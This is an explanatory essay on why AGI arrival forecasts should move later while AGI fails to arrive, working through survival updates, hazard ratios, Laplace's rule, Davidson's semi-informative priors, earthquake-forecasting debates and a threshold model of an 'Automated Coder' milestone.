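# How Much AGI Arrival Forecasts Should Lengthen When AGI Does Not Arrive

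## Why a forecast date should move later while nothing happens

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Definitions differ in how much they include, so a forecast of its arrival date means little unless the forecaster specifies one. Researchers, company leaders and forecasting sites have published such dates for years, and they revise them often. Part of any revision comes from the passage of time alone, because a forecast date should move later as time passes without AGI arriving. But readers usually assume that an earlier date means the forecaster saw something encouraging and a later date means a disappointment.

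A date forecast is a probability distribution over possible arrival dates, even when the forecaster publishes a single year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The lower and upper quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%. The mode is the single most likely year, and it can be well before the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had misreported how far its forecasts had moved by comparing its old mode with new figures of a different kind.

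Waiting for a bus shows most of what happens to such a distribution over time. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave students this problem. A tourist reaches a bus stop with no timetable at 11:30 in the evening. Buses come every half hour, but only 60% of routes run this late. If the tourist's route is still running, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. At 11:30, then, each interval has a 10% chance of bringing the bus, and there is a 40% chance that no bus will come tonight. If the chance is spread evenly within each interval, the lower quartile is about 11:42 and the median is 11:55. There is no upper quartile before midnight, because the chance that the bus comes by then is only 60%.

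The tourist waits, and no bus comes. The tourist can now rule out the minutes that have passed, so the probabilities of the remaining arrival times must rise to add up to 100% again.

| Time, with no bus so far | Chance of a bus before midnight | Chance in the next five minutes | Median arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11:30 | 60% | 10% | 11:55 |
| 11:35 | 55.6% | 11.1% | 11:57:30 |
| 11:40 | 50% | 12.5% | midnight |
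| 11:45 | 42.9% | 14.3% | not tonight |
| 11:55 | 20% | 20% | not tonight |

The third column is the hazard, the chance that the event happens in the next stretch of time given that it has not happened yet. Over the 25-minute wait, the hazard doubles while the chance of getting a bus at all falls by two thirds. Falk and colleagues show that both changes follow from Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) whenever the searcher is unsure that the thing is there to find and every remaining slot started out equally likely. People tend to feel that the two changes contradict each other.

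The change in the last column is the survival update, the change in a forecast made only because the event has not happened yet. The baseline drift is the size of this update per unit of time. For the first ten minutes, the tourist's median moves half a minute later for every minute of waiting. The remaining time, which is the forecast date minus the present, still shrinks from 25 minutes to 20, so a forecast date can move later while the event gets closer. Just after 11:40, the probability of "no bus tonight" passes one half, and the median no longer falls within the evening.

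Medical statisticians routinely make the same correction. Their survival function gives the probability that the event has not happened by a given time, and *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) defines the median as the time at which that function crosses one half. A patient who is alive five years after diagnosis needs a new curve, because the old one still includes the chance of dying in years the patient has already lived through. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020), a guide to these methods, replaces the original survival probabilities with probabilities conditional on having survived to the new prediction date, so the expected date of death can move later even if the patient's health has not changed.

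### Why the forecaster cannot just move the date now

There is an obvious objection. If a forecaster knows today that next year's date will be later, why not publish the later date today? The objection appeals to a real rule of probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: the probability someone holds now must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing the evidence. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

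P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

Statisticians also call this rule the law of iterated expectations. A consistent forecaster's successive probabilities form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) uses this property as the gold standard for judging whether forecasts have evolved as they should.

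The objection wrongly assumes that next year's forecast date will certainly be later. The event might happen during the year, and the forecast date would then become the date it happened.

Take a forecaster who, on 1 January 2027, gives some event a constant hazard of 5% a year. The mean wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years, so the mean arrival date is the start of 2047. By 1 January 2028 one of two things has happened:

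- The event arrived during 2027. The chance of this is 4.9% (slightly under 5%, because the hazard applies continuously and only while the event is still to come). The arrival date is now known, on average about the middle of 2027, which is 19.5 years earlier than the forecast.
- The event did not arrive. The chance of this is 95.1%. The hazard is still 5% and the mean wait is still 20 years, but the 20 years now start from 2028. The mean date is the start of 2048, exactly one year later than before.

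The forecast date has a 4.9% chance of falling by 19.5 years, if AGI arrives, and a 95.1% chance of rising by one year, if it does not. Multiplied by its chance, each change comes to about 0.95 years, so the two cancel and the average over all futures stays at 2047. The date has to move later in the futures without arrival to balance the few in which it falls by about two decades.

Moving the date to 2048 in advance would break this balance. It would also be hard to know where to stop, since the forecaster can foresee a further slip to 2049 if the event doesn't happen in 2028 either, and another after that. A forecaster who moved the date in advance for every foreseeable slip would end up forecasting that the event never happens, while still believing it has a 5% chance of happening each year.

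This forecaster will look bad to anyone who keeps a record of the forecasts. The chance that ten years pass without the event is 60.7%, so the most likely history is one in which the mean date moves one year later each year, from 2047 to 2057, even though the forecaster's opinion about the event has not changed.

Gregory Lewis made the general version of this argument in *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023). He was replying in part to Yudkowsky, who had written on Facebook of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and wondered whether Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts from many people, was doing something wrong. Lewis answers that the rule fixes only the mean of one's future forecasts. The distribution around that mean can be lopsided, and if it is, the direction of the next change is predictable. I think "predictable" is used in two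 senses in this dispute.

A forecaster can predict the direction in which a forecast will probably move next even when the expected change, averaged over all possible outcomes by their probability, is zero. Only a nonzero expected change would show that the forecaster had made a mistake.

Lopsided revisions can also favour earlier dates. Lewis argues more generally that new information usually confirms whatever a forecaster already thinks most likely, and for a date with a long late tail, the most likely outcome is earlier than the mean. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to a wait of about 10 years and 30% to a wait of about 60, for a mean of 25. If evidence soon settles which it is, the mean has a 70% chance of falling by 15 years and a 30% chance of rising by 35. The forecast is therefore likely to shorten, though the expected change is still zero. The survival update accounts only for elapsed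 time, and other evidence can move the date in the opposite direction.

The exact balance also holds only for probabilities and the mean date, whereas most AGI forecasters publish medians. They have little choice, because anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving has no finite mean date. In the 5% case the median wait is 13.9 years. A year without arrival moves the median date one year later, just as it does the mean, but arrival during that year moves the median only about 13.4 years earlier, compared with 19.5 for the mean. So, averaged over both outcomes, the median date moves about 0.3 years later in the first year. A forecaster who publishes medians should therefore expect some lengthening on average, as well as in the typical year.

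### The same effect in deadline questions

Many forecasting questions ask for the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date, such as 1 January 2037. At the start of 2027, the forecaster with the 5% hazard would answer 39.3%. After one year without the event, only nine years of the window remain, and the answer falls to 36.2%. It falls to 22.1% after five such years and to 4.9% after nine.

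Yudkowsky's equation explains the first drop, from 39.3% to 36.2%. There is a 4.9% chance that AGI arrives during 2027, which would raise the probability of arrival by the fixed end date to 100%, and a 95.1% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 36.2%. The weighted average is 39.3%, the starting probability. The chance of arrival within the next ten years, counted from each new date, stays at 39.3% throughout. So two people with identical beliefs can report different trends, a falling number if the end date is fixed and a flat one if the window moves with the calendar.

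When AGI does not arrive, the same update to the same distribution lowers the chance of arrival by 2037 and moves the mean date from 2047 to 2048. The effect is therefore not a quirk of deadlines, and asking "what date will X happen?" would not remove it, contrary to a possible reply that Lewis mentions.

The probability that an event will happen by a deadline should fall while nothing happens, and ignoring that fall can change what a set of forecasts seems to show. In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) looked for signs of insider trading on Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract's price serves as a probability. He scored each deadline contract by how far its price had moved towards the right answer just before the event became public. Among contracts on formal regulatory decisions in the post-2024 period, the median score was −0.21, meaning the price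 had fallen by about a fifth of the gap between its opening level and certainty. This made traders appear to be betting against the truth, but the median was −0.02 after Nechepurenko subtracted the expected fall.

For military, geopolitical and corporate events in the same period, the correction explained only part of the apparent error, moving the median from −0.55 to −0.34. For regulatory announcements it made almost no difference (−0.80 became −0.84). The samples are also small. Only 88 of 12,708 candidate markets produced a score, and only 12 of those scores were robust to a small shift in the assumed time of the event. Still, in the first group nearly all of the apparent error came from comparing prices with a baseline of no change.

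### What this means for AGI dates

People who compare AGI forecasts over time usually measure each revision against no change. Most forecasts shortened sharply after 2020. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus median went from 50 years away in 2020 to 2033 as of February 2026, even after rising by two years over the previous year. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also moved their medians later during 2025. Many forecasts then moved earlier again, and by November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected an AI able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Measured against no change, all of the lengthening in 2025 looks like a retreat, though some of it was due simply because another year had passed without AGI. The shortening before and after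 it looks smaller than it was, because the forecasters' other evidence had to offset the effect of time passing without AGI before it could move the date earlier. Even a forecaster who names the same year twice, twelve months apart, has in effect shortened their forecast, because with a constant hazard, holding the date still for a year takes a full year's worth of evidence that AGI is closer.

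## Calculating the baseline drift from a forecast distribution

A full forecast distribution published in January implies the median that the forecaster should give the following January if AGI has not arrived and they have learned nothing else. Anyone can calculate that median from the old distribution, without knowing anything about AI.

### The percentile rule

If a forecast put a p percent chance on AGI arriving in the period that has just passed without it, the new median is the date that used to be at percentile 50 + p/2.

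A forecast can be treated as 100 points of probability spread over future dates, with any chance of "never" placed after the last date. If AGI does not arrive during a period that held p of those points, 100 − p points remain. Half of these, (100 − p)/2, fall between today and the new median. The old forecast also had the p eliminated points before that date, so the new median was at percentile p + (100 − p)/2 = 50 + p/2 of the old forecast.

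Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the start of 2028, 25% by the start of 2030, 50% by the start of 2035 and 60% by the start of 2039, with the probability spread evenly between those dates. If 2027 passes without AGI, p is 10 and the new median is the old 55th percentile, which falls at the start of 2037, halfway between 2035 and 2039. The median has moved two years later in one year, and the remaining time has grown from eight years to nine. If the forecaster had put the 60% point at the start of 2036 instead, the same 10% would have moved the median by only six months. So the drift depends on how much probability the forecaster gave the past year and how thinly probability was spread just after the old median.

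Other percentiles follow the same logic. The date that becomes percentile q used to be percentile q + p(100 − q)/100. With p at 10, the new lower quartile is the old 32.5th percentile (the middle of 2031 in this example, a move of a year and a half), and the new upper quartile is the old 77.5th. Wang, Crawford and colleagues (2023), in *reslife*, use the general form in software that estimates how much longer a patient or a machine part will last:

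q_α(x) = F⁻¹(1 − (1 − α)S(x)) − x

Here x is the time already survived, S(x) is the original chance of surviving that long, α is the percentile as a fraction, and F⁻¹ converts a percentile into a time. Subtracting x gives the remaining time. With α at 0.5 and S(x) at 0.9, the expression in brackets is 0.55, the 55th percentile again.

The rule also works over several years at once, without calculating the years in between. The forecaster in the example put 25% probability on AGI arriving before the start of 2030. If it has not arrived by then, the new median should be the 62.5th percentile of the old forecast.

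### Drift as a ratio of hazards

Over short periods the percentile rule becomes a ratio. Let h(t) be the hazard at time t and S(t) the chance, on the original forecast, that AGI has still not arrived by then. The median M that the forecaster should hold at time t satisfies

S(M) = S(t)/2

because half of the surviving probability must lie beyond it. At any date, S falls at a rate equal to the hazard there times S. Differentiating both sides with respect to t therefore gives

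h(M) × S(M) × dM/dt = h(t) × S(t)/2

and since S(M) equals S(t)/2, those terms cancel:

dM/dt = h(t)/h(M)

The rate at which the median date moves equals the current hazard divided by the hazard at the median date. For any other quantile, the denominator is the hazard at that quantile. In the example above, the hazard at the start of 2027 is 10% a year. Just after the median date, the forecaster expects 2.5 points of probability a year out of the 50 that would be left, a hazard of 5% a year. The ratio is 2, which matches the two-year move.

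So the remaining time grows only if the hazard is higher now than at the median date. A forecaster whose median moves later by more than a year each year must think AGI is more likely to arrive in the coming year than in the year after the median date, if it has not arrived by then. Many people who say AGI is "still ten years off" would probably deny that.

For the mean date the formula is different. Gupta and Bradley (2008), in *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate*, start from a standard equation for the mean remaining time m(t). With the hazard written as h, it is

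m′(t) = h(t) × m(t) − 1

The −1 appears because each year of waiting shortens the remaining time by a year. The mean arrival date is t + m(t), so adding that year back gives the date's drift, which is the hazard times the mean remaining time. For the forecaster with a 5% hazard and a mean remaining time of 20 years, the drift is 0.05 × 20, or one year per year of waiting. Conservation of expected evidence gives the same product, because the rise in the mean date when AGI does not arrive must balance the chance h that AGI arrives and the date drops by m.

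The mean and the median depend on different parts of the forecast. Moving some probability from 2100 to 2150, both well past the median, raises the drift of the mean but does not change the drift of the median. Bradley and Gupta, in *Limiting Behaviour of the Mean Residual Life*, credit the statistician Muth with the related observation, made in 1977, that the hazard depends only on the present instant, while the mean remaining life depends on the whole future.

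### Why the mean fails and the median survives

*What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains why a forecaster who thinks AGI may never arrive (because of a catastrophe, say, or an indefinite ban) has no finite mean arrival date. Even a 1% chance of "never" makes the mean infinite if "never" counts as a date infinitely far away, and the mean is undefined if "never" counts as no date at all.

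The median depends only on how much probability comes before a given date, so it can still be calculated when "never" is counted as later than every date. It exists as long as more than half of the remaining probability is on actual dates, as it was for the tourist at the bus stop until 11:40.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI never arrives and an 80% chance that it arrives with a constant hazard of 5% a year. The median is 19.6 years away. The overall hazard is 4% a year now and will be 3% at the median date, because if AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance of "never" will have risen to 40%. At first, the median date therefore drifts later by 4/3 ≈ 1.33 years per year. After ten years without AGI, the chance of "never" is 29% and the median is 24.5 years away. After 27.7 years without AGI, the chance of "never" reaches 50% and the forecast no longer has a median.

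The LessWrong post also mentions the conditional mean, the average date among the futures in which AGI does arrive. It is finite here, and it moves exactly one year later for each year that passes without AGI. But it leaves out part of the survival update, the fall from 80% to 71% over those ten years in the chance that AGI comes at all. The writer guesses that most people who state a timeline mean the median, which is how Metaculus and several other forecasting projects define theirs. If a forecaster has real doubt about whether AGI will ever come, the median and the probability of "never" together give information that the mean cannot.

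### How the shape of the hazard sets the size

Two forecasts with the same median can have very different baseline drift. The five in the table below all start with a median of ten years and are then updated as AGI fails to arrive.

| Hazard | Drift at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Median after 10 years without AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | year 20 |
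| Uniform over a 20-year window | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | window closed | year 15 |
| Rising (Weibull, shape 2) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | year 14.1 |
| Rising, then falling (lognormal, σ = 1) | 0 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.24 | year 19.6 |
| Falling (Laplace's rule) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | year 30 |

The drift is measured in years per year. With a constant hazard, the hazard now equals the hazard at the median, so their ratio is one regardless of how high the hazard is.

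The uniform forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive within 20 years and considers every date in that window equally likely. As time passes without AGI, the same total probability is spread over a shorter window, and the median is always at the midpoint of the time remaining. The hazard at that midpoint is twice the current hazard, so the median date moves half a year later for each year that passes.

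The Weibull distribution, which engineers use for parts that wear out, has a hazard that rises or falls as a power of time. With a shape parameter of 2, the hazard rises in direct proportion to time. The drift is then t/M, where t is the elapsed time and M, the median date, is the square root of t² + 100. The drift starts at zero because the forecaster gives almost no probability to the first few months, so their passing without AGI rules out very little. It then rises towards one without reaching it.

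In a lognormal forecast, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak and then declines. In the table's version, the middle half of the probability runs from 5 to about 20 years. The drift is 0.36 after one year and passes one after about three and a half years. It takes longer to reach one if the forecaster is more confident. If σ is 0.5, so that the middle half runs from 7 to 14 years, the drift is 0.41 after five years, 0.88 after ten and barely above one after twenty.

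The drift of a Weibull or lognormal forecast depends heavily on its start date. A lognormal forecast that starts today has a drift near zero for the coming months. A lognormal forecast that starts from the beginning of AI research in the 1950s may already be far into its tail, with a drift above one.

The spread of the forecast can also change with each year that AGI does not arrive. Under a constant hazard, every quantile moves one year later, so the distribution shifts without changing shape. For the uniform forecaster, the lower quartile moves 0.75 years later and the upper quartile 0.25 years, so the forecast narrows. Under Laplace's rule, the lower quartile moves 1.33 years later and the upper quartile 4 years, so the forecast widens.

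Uncertainty about how hard the problem is can make a forecaster's hazard fall over time, even as more people work on AGI every year. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is either easy, with a hazard of 20% a year, or hard, with a hazard of 2%, and considers the two equally likely. The overall hazard is 11% and the median is nine years away. Five years without AGI reduce the chance of "easy" from 50% to 29%, because an easy AGI would probably have come by then. The overall hazard falls to 7.2%, although the hazard in each case is unchanged. The median is now 18.3 years away, so the median date has moved more than 14 years later over those five years.

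The LessWrong discussion *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* describes a less tidy version of this forecaster, who expects AGI before 2050 but, if it had not arrived by then, would conclude that AGI was impossible, that it needed much more advanced technology, or that civilisation had collapsed. This forecaster should expect small revisions for some time and very large ones later.

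### What the earthquake debate adds

Seismologists worked through this mathematics while debating whether a long quiet period brings the next earthquake closer. Davis, Jackson and Kagan (1989), in *The longer it has been since the last earthquake*, found that as the quiet period continues, the expected time to the next earthquake eventually grows. Most people would expect it to shrink, because strain builds up on a fault until the fault slips.

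They assumed that the intervals between earthquakes follow a lognormal distribution, and they treated the current quiet period, which they called a "seismic drought", as evidence about that distribution. Each year without an earthquake raises their estimates of the average interval and its variance. Once the drought outlasts the estimated average interval, the estimated risk begins to fall.

At Parkfield in California, magnitude 6 earthquakes had occurred roughly every 22 years, most recently in 1966. The method gave about a 34% chance of another within five years, much lower than earlier estimates, and this chance was expected to drop further with each uneventful year after 1988. The earthquake came in 2004. On the Mojave segment of the San Andreas Fault, the same method hardly changed the estimated risk, because the time since the last earthquake was only just approaching the average interval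 and one more quiet year adds little to a record of ten earthquakes.

Sornette and Knopoff (1997), in *The Paradox of the Expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, showed that the tail of the distribution determines how the expected remaining time changes as the quiet period lengthens. This time shrinks if the tail falls off faster than an exponential curve and grows if the tail falls off more slowly. It stays constant only for the exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard. The mean date is the current date plus the expected remaining time, so its drift is one plus the slope of the expected remaining time.

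| Distribution of waiting times | Change in remaining time per year | Drift of the mean date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic (event on a known date) | −1 | 0 |
| Uniform | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half of a bell curve, at the start | −0.36 | 0.64 |
| Exponential | 0 | 1 |
| Weibull, rising hazard | negative | below 1 |
| Weibull, falling hazard | positive | above 1 |
| Lognormal | negative, then positive | below 1, then above |
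| Power law with exponent 3, after its minimum wait | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Power law with a latest possible date | positive, then negative | above 1, then below |

Under a power law, the expected remaining wait grows as time passes, but adding a latest possible date makes it eventually shrink. Sornette and Knopoff warn that nobody can identify such a cutoff from a finite record, because the next interval might be longer than any before it. AGI forecasters have no record of past intervals, so the far end of their distributions rests on judgment. This is another reason to prefer medians, whose drift depends on the hazard at two dates and not on the whole tail.

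Sornette and Knopoff found another source of lengthening, which affects even a forecaster who is certain that the hazard is constant, because the forecaster usually has to estimate its value. The standard estimate of the average interval is the total time observed divided by the number of intervals, counting the current unfinished one. With n intervals, each quiet year adds 1/n years to the estimated wait, so the forecast date moves 1 + 1/n years later. With ten intervals, the drift is 1.1. Something that has never happened has only the unfinished interval, so the estimated wait equals the time elapsed so far and the drift is 2.

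The physicist Corral noted in *Time-Decreasing Hazard and Increasing Time until the Next Earthquake* that these are different mechanisms. Davis, Jackson and Kagan's expected wait lengthened partly because they revised the distribution, whereas Corral looked for lengthening under a fixed distribution and measured it directly in earthquake catalogues. Worldwide, earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more occur about six times a year. Soon after one, the expected wait for the next is about 2 months. It rises to 2.2 months after 2 months without one, and to 2.4 months after a quiet year. Over the same period, the hazard falls from about 0.7 a month to 0.5 and then 0.4. Multiplying the hazard by the expected wait gives a drift of roughly 1.4 at first, 1.1 after 2 months and about 1 after a year.

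Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, tested the opposite view, that a long quiet period raises the danger of a large earthquake, using a published forecast. A 1979 study had marked zones of high, medium and low earthquake potential around the Pacific, partly according to how long each had been quiet. More than 40 large earthquakes occurred in the following decade, which was enough data for Kagan and Jackson to reject the hypothesis.

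Neely, Salditch and colleagues (2022), in *A More Realistic Earthquake Probability Model Using Long-Term Fault Memory*, object to models in which the probability of an earthquake levels off or declines once the wait has passed the average interval. The Mojave section of the San Andreas has a large earthquake every 135 years on average and last had one in 1857. Under a lognormal model, the 30-year probability was 34% in 2022, about the same as in the 1990s, and would soon fall. Neely and colleagues consider this unrealistic because strain is still building up. In their model, the probability always rises between earthquakes.

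Part of the disagreement is about what is being forecast. Corral warns against confusing earthquakes on one fault with earthquakes anywhere in an area, and a single fault can get closer to slipping while the expected wait for the next earthquake in the wider region grows. The rest is about how to interpret a long period without an earthquake. Strain may have built up over a quiet century, or the fault may slip less often than people thought. AGI forecasters face the same question. A year without AGI is another year of work towards it, which is a reason to expect a rising hazard and a drift below one. It is also some evidence that AGI is harder than expected, which is a reason to expect a falling hazard and a drift above one.

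### Laplace's rule and Davidson's model

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson built a model of AGI arrival around the second reading. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not arrived. He asked what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive.

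The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century method for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow given only that it has risen every day so far. Here, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every possible value of that chance is assumed to be equally likely at first. After n failures in a row, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2), as if one success and one failure had been seen before the record began. With 64 failed years by 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

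Davidson thinks this is far too generous, because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. He replaces the fixed starting point with two adjustable numbers. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year of trying. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast failure wears that chance down. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

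1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2 and v is 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates the effect of v. If the initial chance is 1/100, a hundred failures reduce it to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. A forecaster with many virtual successes is already fairly sure how hard the problem is, so learns little from another failure.

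To choose N, Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious projects. Among 11 past goals that serious scientific fields had pursued, for example, the median time to completion was 75 years. He called all the comparisons fairly weak and chose a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. With one virtual success, 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He reached an overall estimate of 8% after also counting trials by research effort and by computing power and reserving a 10% probability for AGI being impossible.

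Davidson did not set out to measure drift, but his formula determines it. With one virtual success, the chance of k more failures after the first n is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + k − 1)

This probability equals one half when k = N + n − 1, so the median wait is N + n − 1 years. Each further year without AGI raises n by one, which lengthens the median wait by a year. Since a year has also passed, the median date moves two years later.

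This result does not depend on N. Under Laplace's rule, the median was 65 years away at the end of 2020, in 2085, and a year later it was 66 years away, in 2087. With Davidson's 1/300, it was 363 years away at the end of 2020, in 2383, and a year later it was in 2385. Both medians moved by two years, even though the second forecaster learned very little and lowered the chance of AGI in the next year only from 1/364 to 1/365. When the median is very distant, a small change in the hazard is enough to move it by two years.

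The number of virtual successes does matter. To a close approximation, the drift of the median is 2 raised to the power 1/v.

| Virtual successes | Drift of the median |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.07 |

Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, which give a drift of two to four years per year. For these values, the mean arrival date is infinite even if AGI is certain to arrive eventually, because the distribution has such a heavy tail.

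Counting trials by research effort can increase the drift further. In this version of the model, each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers is one trial. Davidson assumed that the number of researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4% a year after that. A year now would then contain more than two and a half times as many trials as a year near the distant median. Because the trials that fail this year would take much longer to replace later, each failed year would move the median back by about five years.

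These figures probably do not apply directly to forecasts made in 2026, because Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. He lists this as a weakness of the framework. His central estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2100 is now far from most published forecasts, which rely on that evidence. Forecasters who judge the difficulty of AGI mainly from the abilities of current systems already have a fairly firm view of it, so one more year without AGI should change their view less. In Davidson's terms, they have more virtual successes, and the drift is closer to one.

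The long record of failure is weaker evidence against AGI arriving soon than sceptics sometimes suggest. By Davidson's formula, 64 years without AGI lower a starting annual chance of 1/300 by only 18%, and one of 1/100 by 39%. On this evidence, a person would give AGI by 2036 a very low probability only if they had expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

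### When "always thirty years away" is consistent

People joke that AGI has always been thirty years away. A forecaster could consistently give that same median every year by assuming a constant hazard, with a 2.3% chance that AGI arrives in any given year if it has not arrived already.

A consistent forecast can still be wrong, and a long enough period without AGI is evidence against it. If the hazard is constant and the median stays D years away, the probability that AGI does not arrive within T years is 2^(−T/D).

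| Median always this far away | Chance of arrival in the next year | Chance of ten years without arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 29% | 3% |
| 5 years | 13% | 25% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 50% |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 79% |

If someone had said "thirty years" every year from 1956 to 2026, their forecasts would have implied about a 20% chance that AGI would not arrive in that period. Its absence is therefore only weak evidence against those forecasts. Saying "two years" every year for a decade implies a 3% chance that AGI does not arrive in that decade, so if it hasn't arrived by the end, a listener should seriously doubt that the hazard was ever 29% a year.

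The forecast becomes inconsistent when the forecaster's other beliefs do not fit a constant hazard. Suppose someone says that AGI is 30 years away and has no chance of arriving in the next five. For those five years p is zero, so by the percentile rule the median date should not move, and the distance should shrink from 30 years to 25. If the date slips by five years instead, none of the slip comes from the survival update. The forecaster either received new evidence for a later date or should have given one to begin with.

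Refitting the distribution each year can produce the same mistake. A forecaster who fits a new lognormal every January, with a median 30 years from that day, gives almost no probability to the coming year yet moves the median a full year later each time. Forecasts that extrapolate measured progress to a level well above current AI may also make this mistake.

A forecaster can also be inconsistent by moving the median too little. Someone who is unsure how hard AGI is, and who reasons as Davidson does, should move the median date two years later for every year without AGI. To keep forecasting that AGI is thirty years away, they need enough good news each year to move the median date about one year earlier. If they report no such news, they are failing to learn from the absence of AGI.

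Asking forecasters for the probability of AGI in the coming year does much to distinguish these cases. A forecaster who is justified in repeating "thirty years" should answer about 2%.

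## Deciding what counts as no news

Davidson's imaginary forecaster, isolated since 1956, hears little except that AGI has not arrived, but real forecasters follow AI closely. A year without AGI should move their forecasts by a different amount if AI systems improved exactly as expected than if they stopped improving. "No news" can mean three things, each with its own baseline drift.

| What the forecaster learns in a year | Drift of the forecast date, in years per year |
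| --- | --- |
| AGI has not arrived, and nothing else | The current hazard divided by the hazard at the median date, often between 0.5 and 2 |
| AGI has not arrived, and measured progress matched expectations | 0 if the forecaster knows what level of progress AGI requires, more if not |
| AGI has not arrived, and measured progress stopped | 1, or more if the forecaster now expects slower progress in future |

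The right baseline depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how much a forecaster learned from everything they saw during the year should compare the new date with the one implied by non-arrival alone, but to find out whether AI progress beat the forecaster's expectations, they should use the date implied by a year of progress on trend.

### Extrapolating to a known level

A threshold model extrapolates a measured quantity until it reaches the level taken to mean AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple one with three inputs. It forecasts a milestone on the way to AGI called Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

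The measured quantity is the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at AI companies. A speed-up of 1x means no help at all, so the model tracks the speed-up minus one and assumes that this grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20x. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

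log₂(19/1) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This puts Automated Coder in May 2028. If growth stays on trend for a year, the speed-up in August 2027 will be 6.3x. The remaining 1.85 doublings will take nine months, so the date will still be May 2028. Automated Coder had no chance of arriving at 6.3x under the model, so p in the percentile rule is zero, and its failure to arrive by August 2027 adds no information.

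If the speed-up is still 2x in August 2027, the remaining 21 months start again from there, and the forecast date slips by a year to May 2029. If only half the expected doublings happen by then, the speed-up will be 3.3x and the date will slip by six months to November 2028. Each month's worth of expected progress that doesn't happen delays the date by a month.

All of this assumes that growth returns to its old pace. A forecaster who sees half the expected doublings might conclude that the doubling time is now ten months. The forecast date would then slip by 21 months in one year, to early 2030, mostly because the forecaster now expects slower growth in the future.

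Forecasters may also find it hard to tell whether a year was on trend. Kokotajlo's estimate that AI currently gives a 2x speed-up is a compromise between very different figures. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4x. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a speed-up of 4x puts Automated Coder in September 2027, and 1.04x puts it in spring 2030. A forecaster who switches from one estimate to another could therefore move the date by years even if AI had not changed.

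### When the required level is uncertain

The zero drift depends on knowing that 20x is enough for an Automated Coder. Nobody has seen one, and the requirement is 32x in the median case of a fuller version of the same model.

Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the required speed-up follows a bell curve, measured in doublings and centred on 20x, with about a two-thirds chance that the requirement lies between 6x and 77x. After a year on trend, the speed-up is 6.3x and there is still no Automated Coder. The forecaster can now rule out every requirement up to 6.3x, a range that held about 16% of the probability. By the percentile rule, the new median is the old 58th percentile, about 27x, and the forecast date moves two months later, to the end of July 2028.

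A second year on trend brings the speed-up to 29x. That rules out just over half of the remaining probability and moves the date another six months later, to February 2029. The drift rose from about 0.2 in the first year to 0.5 in the second because progress had reached the levels that the forecaster considered most likely to be enough.

| Speed-up in August 2027, with no Automated Coder | Date if the requirement is known to be 20x | Date if the requirement is uncertain |
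| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.3x (on trend) | May 2028 | July 2028 |
| 3.3x (half the expected doublings) | November 2028 | December 2028 |
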